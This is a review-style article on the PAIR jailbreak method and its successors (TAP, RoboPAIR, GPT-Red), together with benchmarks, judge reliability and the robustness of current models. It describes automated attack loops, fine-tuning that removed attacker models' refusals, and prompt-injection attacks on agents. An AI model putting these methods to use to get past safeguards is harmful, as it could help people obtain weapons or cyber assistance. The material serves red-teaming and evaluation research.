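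They next argued that models learn from web data, so anything a jailbreak elicits is available through a search engine. This was reasonable for the models and requests of 2024, particularly with answers cut off at 150 tokens, but it is the weakest of the three arguments today. A model can combine scattered information, adapt it to someone's circumstances and correct their mistakes, and a model that can write and run code can do part of the work. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tests whether attackers can get leading models to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, as it explains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). In those cases the assistance is dangerous even if some of the underlying information is online.

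The remaining reason was that developers can train models on published jailbreaks. The benchmark's results give this some support. GCG's success rate on the GPT models dropped to about 5% after the team released its prompts, a drop they attributed to safety patches. A famous handwritten template that worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna scored 0% on both GPT models, probably for the same reason. But fixing known prompts is easier than fixing the underlying weakness. The template-and-search attack still reached 93% on GPT-3.5 and 78% on GPT-4. Developers also can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

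The archived prompts were written for models from 2023 and early 2024, so they probably pose little risk now. The three arguments are much less convincing as a case for publishing new jailbreaks of the most capable current models.

### The leaderboard today

JailbreakBench has become mostly a historical record. Its submission rules still cover Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The latest release of its software, version 1.0.0, dates from about mid-2024, and the last recorded code change came roughly a year later. In May 2026, the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, listed its last update as September 2024 and showed about 30,000 downloads. Later studies continue to use the dataset's requests, although the leaderboard has fallen out of use.

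Stanford's AIMS database of AI measurements marks *JailbreakBench* as saturated, meaning scores are too close to the limit to separate the entries. The best attack in the final paper scored between 78% and 93% on all four models. The team had planned to add models and periodically retest the commercial ones, though according to the dataset's documentation, no major updates were expected.

### Criticism of attack success rates

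JailbreakBench standardised the judge and the requests, but much of the field continued to report success rates from different set-ups. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argued that many comparisons between these rates are meaningless because the rates measure different things. One paper they examined had reported 89% for a new method and 31% for GCG on the same model. The new method had drawn 392 answers per request and kept the most promising, while GCG had one answer. If each answer has just a 1% chance of being a jailbreak, the chance of at least one in 392 is

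1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent the requests repeatedly without any jailbreak. In 50 tries per request at a high temperature, Llama-2-7B gave at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In the study from which they took the requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on this model, under a slightly different judge. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, so both figures make the model look less safe than it is. Of ten requests about political activities, they found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. JailbreakBench also took its categories from OpenAI's policies, and its requests for expert advice may have the same problem.

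JailbreakBench avoids part of the problem by scoring one answer per request at temperature 0, but its single judge may still make different errors on different models or attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that each comply half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. If the judge's errors are mostly misses on the first model and mostly false positives on the second, the observed rates could be 46% and 60%, which would make the first model look safer.

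Several groups have measured how inaccurate judges are. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the job caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 84% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. These were small open models with an untuned prompt, so the result is weak evidence about Llama-3-70B, but it shows that a general-purpose model is not automatically a usable judge. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a similar spread among eight published evaluation methods. One found 26% of the real jailbreaks. Another found 99%, but it tended to accept any agreeable answer, and 29% of the answers it accepted were real jailbreaks.

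The harshest criticism of the judges came from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), which used 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, including PAIR. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four established judges did only slightly better than chance on average. False positives most inflated the success rates of attacks that draw up to 10,000 answers per request. Schwinn and colleagues listed PAIR among the attacks that don't use feedback from a judge, although the original version does.

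Their "coin flip" finding applies only to answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, a filter they used to save labelling effort. The filter removed plain refusals, which are the easiest cases, and left a high proportion of answers that the first judge had misclassified. Accuracy across all of a model's answers would be higher. The finding still matters for attack research, because every reported success is an answer that some judge has marked as harmful.

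Both Gao and Schwinn and colleagues recommend multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. This removes false positives but does nothing about missed jailbreaks, as Gao acknowledges. In the earlier example, Llama Guard's precision would be about 95%, and the correction would change its reading from 33% to 31%, even further from the true 80%. Solving the formula for p deals with both kinds of error:

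p = (observed rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR).

However, the error rates must come from the same attack and target as the score. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting them separately for each attack and target, which means paying people to label more answers.

Other researchers have tried to build better judges. *GuidedBench* (2025) uses a stricter guided scoring system and gets much lower success rates, which it attributes to false positives in earlier systems. In October 2026, *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* proposed another method. Schwinn and colleagues suggest requiring several accepted answers per request before counting a success, and they published a set of requests on which judges are more consistent. Using this set makes scores more reliable but leaves out subjects such as subtle propaganda, where harm is hard to recognise.

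FAR.AI's leaderboard ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably, rather than by success rate. Every extra query adds to the cost, so this measure accounts for repeated attempts, which a success rate doesn't show. Like a success rate, it still depends on how the judge decides whether a jailbreak has worked.

These objections don't apply to red-teaming that aims only to find flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that serves as an "existence proof", where one confirmed harmful answer is enough to show a weakness. A PAIR prompt meets that standard if a person has confirmed that it produced a harmful answer, whatever the success rate was.

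## How later red-teaming research used and revised the work

In December 2023, two months after PAIR, researchers at Yale, Google and the security company Robust Intelligence published a stronger attack built on it. Other groups have since adapted PAIR to robots, added it to testing tools, and measured how much its success depends on the attacker model.

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, kept PAIR's basic loop but changed how the search spends its queries. A PAIR stream revises one prompt at a time, so a stream that starts with a poor idea may never recover from it. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries several revisions at once and drops the weakest. Each round has four steps:

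1. Branch: the attacker model writes b different revisions of every prompt still in the search.
2. Prune for relevance: an evaluator model discards revisions that no longer ask for the original content.
3. Attack and assess: the target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. Prune by score: TAP keeps the w highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

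In the experiments b was 4, w was 10, and the search could last ten rounds. With b set to 1 and no pruning, TAP is the same as a single PAIR stream. These are the results on the 50 requests from the first PAIR paper:

| Target model | PAIR success rate | PAIR queries | TAP success rate | TAP queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
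| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

These averages, unlike those in the PAIR paper, appear to include failed attacks. PAIR never succeeded on Llama-2, yet its average there was 60 queries, the maximum allowed. Dividing the average by the success rate therefore gives the average number of queries per successful jailbreak, which for GPT-4 is 66 with PAIR and 32 with TAP.

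The comparison is slightly uneven because PAIR was limited to 60 queries, while TAP could send up to 40 in a single round. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged almost twice PAIR's query limit, so its lead there may come partly from the larger budget. GPT-4 also served as both the search judge and the final judge, so an answer it wrongly scored as a success during the search could be counted as a success in the results too. But Mehrotra and colleagues also labelled the answers themselves, without knowing which attack had produced them, and got qualitatively similar results.

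Most of the gain came from branching. Without it, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the relevance check, the success rate fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. The drop to 72% is only six requests, but it has a plausible explanation: off-topic prompts can displace relevant ones among the ten that TAP keeps.

### RoboPAIR

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, adapted PAIR to make robots perform harmful actions. They attacked Dolphins, an open self-driving model from NVIDIA; the Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o as its planner; and the Go2, a commercial robot dog that used GPT-3.5. All five authors were at Penn, and they included three who had worked on PAIR (Robey, Hassani and Pappas), but not Chao.

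PAIR itself did poorly. Its prompts often got the model to write a story or an explanation when the attacker needed commands, and any code it did elicit often called functions that the robot didn't have. RoboPAIR gives the attacker model a list of the robot's functions and adds a syntax checker, another language model that scores whether the code would run. The search stops early only if the judge and the checker both give the top score. The researchers tried seven harmful actions on each system, five times each:

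| Target system | Direct request | Handwritten template | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphins | 5/35 | 33/35 | 9/35 | 35/35 |
| Jackal | 1/35 | 30/35 | 5/35 | 35/35 |
| Go2 | 3/35 | 31/35 | 17/35 | 35/35 |

RoboPAIR's perfect score is less impressive given the template's score, which required no search. Robey and colleagues themselves asked whether automated attacks were necessary against these robots. They argued that whether an action is harmful depends on the robot's surroundings. For example, walking forward is harmless unless someone is in the way, and a model trained to refuse harmful text may not detect the difference.

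The experiments also needed more access than an ordinary attacker might have. For the Go2, the researchers extracted the robot's system prompt, ran the search on OpenAI's models, and then read the resulting prompts to the robot through its phone app. The attacks on the Jackal and the Go2 required physical access. Dolphins produced driving plans but did not control a car. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists computing requirements and the need for significant access to the target as limitations of RoboPAIR and similar attacks.

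### Use in benchmarks and industry

PAIR soon became a standard attack for comparison. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Their software includes an implementation of PAIR that other researchers have reused. They found that no attack worked well on every model and no defence worked well against every attack. They also found that the length of the target model's answers could change success rates by up to 30%, at least with the phrase-matching judges common in earlier work. HarmBench therefore fixes the length at 512 tokens, compared with 150 in PAIR's experiments.

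Microsoft's red team develops PyRIT, an open-source testing tool that includes both PAIR and TAP, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). *PyRIT* (2024) reports that the team had used the tool in more than 100 operations by late 2024, though this figure doesn't show how often anyone chose PAIR. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better, which supports Chao's decision not to use gradients. But many of the basic techniques were handwritten, and some of the most effective attacks combined weaknesses in the model with weaknesses in the software around it, combinations that PAIR does not search for.

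There is less evidence that developers use PAIR on their own products. Robey and colleagues wrote that PAIR is widely used to stress-test production models, and cited documents from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Anthropic document is a study of models trained to deceive, so it is poor evidence of how the company tests the Claude models it releases.

Google researchers needed jailbreaks for their work on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They tried a PAIR-style loop and abandoned it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that the loop was not significantly better than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each prompt once. In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, an attack that rephrases a request with five persuasion techniques and never revises its prompts was nearly as effective as PAIR on Gemini models. Both results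 fit PAIR's own experiments, in which later rounds added little.

### The capability gap between attacker and target

In the largest study of PAIR-style attacks, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how success depends on the attacker and target models. They ran more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 different targets, using PAIR, TAP and two other attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. For each pair, they took the best result from any attack on 50 HarmBench requests, counting a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. A judge that was not used in the search scored the answers afterwards.

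The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training, because a model that refuses to write jailbreaks will score badly as an attacker however capable it is. They fine-tuned 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples until the models stopped refusing. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. Average attack success rose almost linearly with the attacker's exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Success fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, and quickly above it.

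Panfilov and colleagues modelled this with the log-odds of the scores, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). If a is the attacker's exam score and t is the target's, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

and their median fit across targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

When the two models are equally capable, δ is 0 and the predicted success rate is 31%. The predicted rate is 68% when the attacker scores 80% on the exam and the target scores 62%, and it falls to 9% if they swap roles.

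The three sizes of Llama-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 were exceptions to the pattern, as all four were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suggested that Llama-2 refuses too readily, including some harmless requests, and that the Llama-3 model had probably trained on adversarial prompts. Later Llama models returned to the trend. The exceptions show that safety training can make a fairly weak model robust, which complicates the explanation for the trend. Newer models tend to be more capable, but their developers have also had longer to improve their safeguards, and the study can't fully separate the effects of capability and safeguards.

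Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's ability mattered a great deal once its refusals were removed. GPT-3.5's refusals had therefore probably hidden this effect in PAIR's comparison of attackers, where GPT-3.5 came last despite being more capable than Vicuna. However, Panfilov and colleagues didn't test GPT-3.5 as an attacker, and its trouble with PAIR's output format may also have contributed to its low ranking.

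The choice of search judge mattered less. In tests with two fixed attackers and a range of judges, PAIR succeeded at least once in 25 attempts on about the same share of requests regardless of the judge. A better judge helped only to identify the most promising prompt. This is further evidence that PAIR's attackers gained little from feedback, at least for the two small models tested.

Panfilov and colleagues also used their curve to predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. This prediction is the most speculative part of the study. It represents a person by an assumed exam score of 89.8%, but people can invent new kinds of attack and carry what they learn from one request to the next, which the tested methods don't do. The prediction also depends on exam scores remaining a good guide to attacking skill. The researchers acknowledged that special training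 could make a weak model a much stronger attacker than its score suggests.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since trained a model to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and went through about as much reinforcement learning as a recent production model. PAIR only gives its attacker instructions and never changes its weights. GPT-Red trained alongside a group of defender models, earning a reward when it made a defender fail, while each defender earned one for resisting and completing its original task. Training against a single defender had often led the attacker to settle on a few tricks, but a varied group pushed it to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

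GPT-Red mainly attacks by prompt injection, either directly, in a chat message that tries to override a developer's instructions, or indirectly, through something an agent reads, such as a web page or email. In a recreated public competition on indirect injection, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Training explains only part of the gap, because being able to test attacks on the defender also helped. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote one attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test attacks first. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and still beat it when both could test attacks, so training improved its attacks well beyond what its general ability would predict.

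OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This test was adaptive in that GPT-Red could revise its attacks after trying them on the model. But GPT-Red had finished training before it attacked GPT-5.6, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The model was less robust when Wallace and colleagues tested it on strong attacks, datasets and domains they had kept out of its training. Its resistance rate on these ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although labelling errors and ambiguous cases sometimes made a perfect score impossible.

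None of these figures measures resistance to the jailbreaks that PAIR studied, where the user asks for harmful content. GPT-Red's training included some of these jailbreaks, but Wallace and colleagues note that it was trained less on them and plan to add more.

They also tested whether an attacker does better by revising one attack or by making many independent attempts. Revising did better for the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased. PAIR's experiments had favoured many independent attempts. The results probably differ because a stronger attacker makes better use of feedback, while PAIR's attacker got stuck in a loop during long conversations. But the set-ups differed in other ways. The newer test used direct injections, and its attacker was an internal OpenAI model without GPT-Red's training. That attacker could also see more than PAIR's, including the probabilities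 of the target's tokens. Google had disappointing results with a PAIR-style loop, which is a reason not to assume that revision always helps.

Wallace and colleagues cite both PAIR and TAP, but group them with methods that optimise adversarial suffixes and often need white-box access or many queries, a description that fits GCG better than PAIR. Like PAIR, GPT-Red sends an attack, reads the response and revises the attack, so the two are much closer than that grouping suggests.

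### Robustness of current models

The leading models of 2026 resist jailbreaks much better than those PAIR attacked, but some are much easier to jailbreak than others. In July, FAR.AI jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, while the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood its attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Estimating the cost of a jailbreak comes closer to measuring how well a model resists a determined attacker than running a fixed set of prompts does.

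Results for newer models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. In November, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking the chemical safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 6.2% chance of breaking its biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chemical figure was 1.4%. These are low rates for one attempt, but PAIR made up to 90. If attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed at least once with probability

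1 − (1 − 0.057)¹⁰ ≈ 44%

for Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards, and about 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra's. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions. Unless it also adapts them to each new model, an attacker who did so could expect a higher success rate.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on December 1, 2026, introduced an index that combines four public tests with a new test of whether models' refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index also checks that models still answer harmless requests, so a model can't earn a high score by refusing everything. Developers have had the most opportunity to train against common techniques, so a good score is weaker evidence that a model would resist an attack designed for it.

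Outside tests of commercial models also measure more than safety training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes combining the model's training with monitoring and safeguards that block content. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes safeguards tailored to each model, and OpenAI treats all of these models as highly capable in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If an attack on such a system fails, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked an answer that the model would have given.
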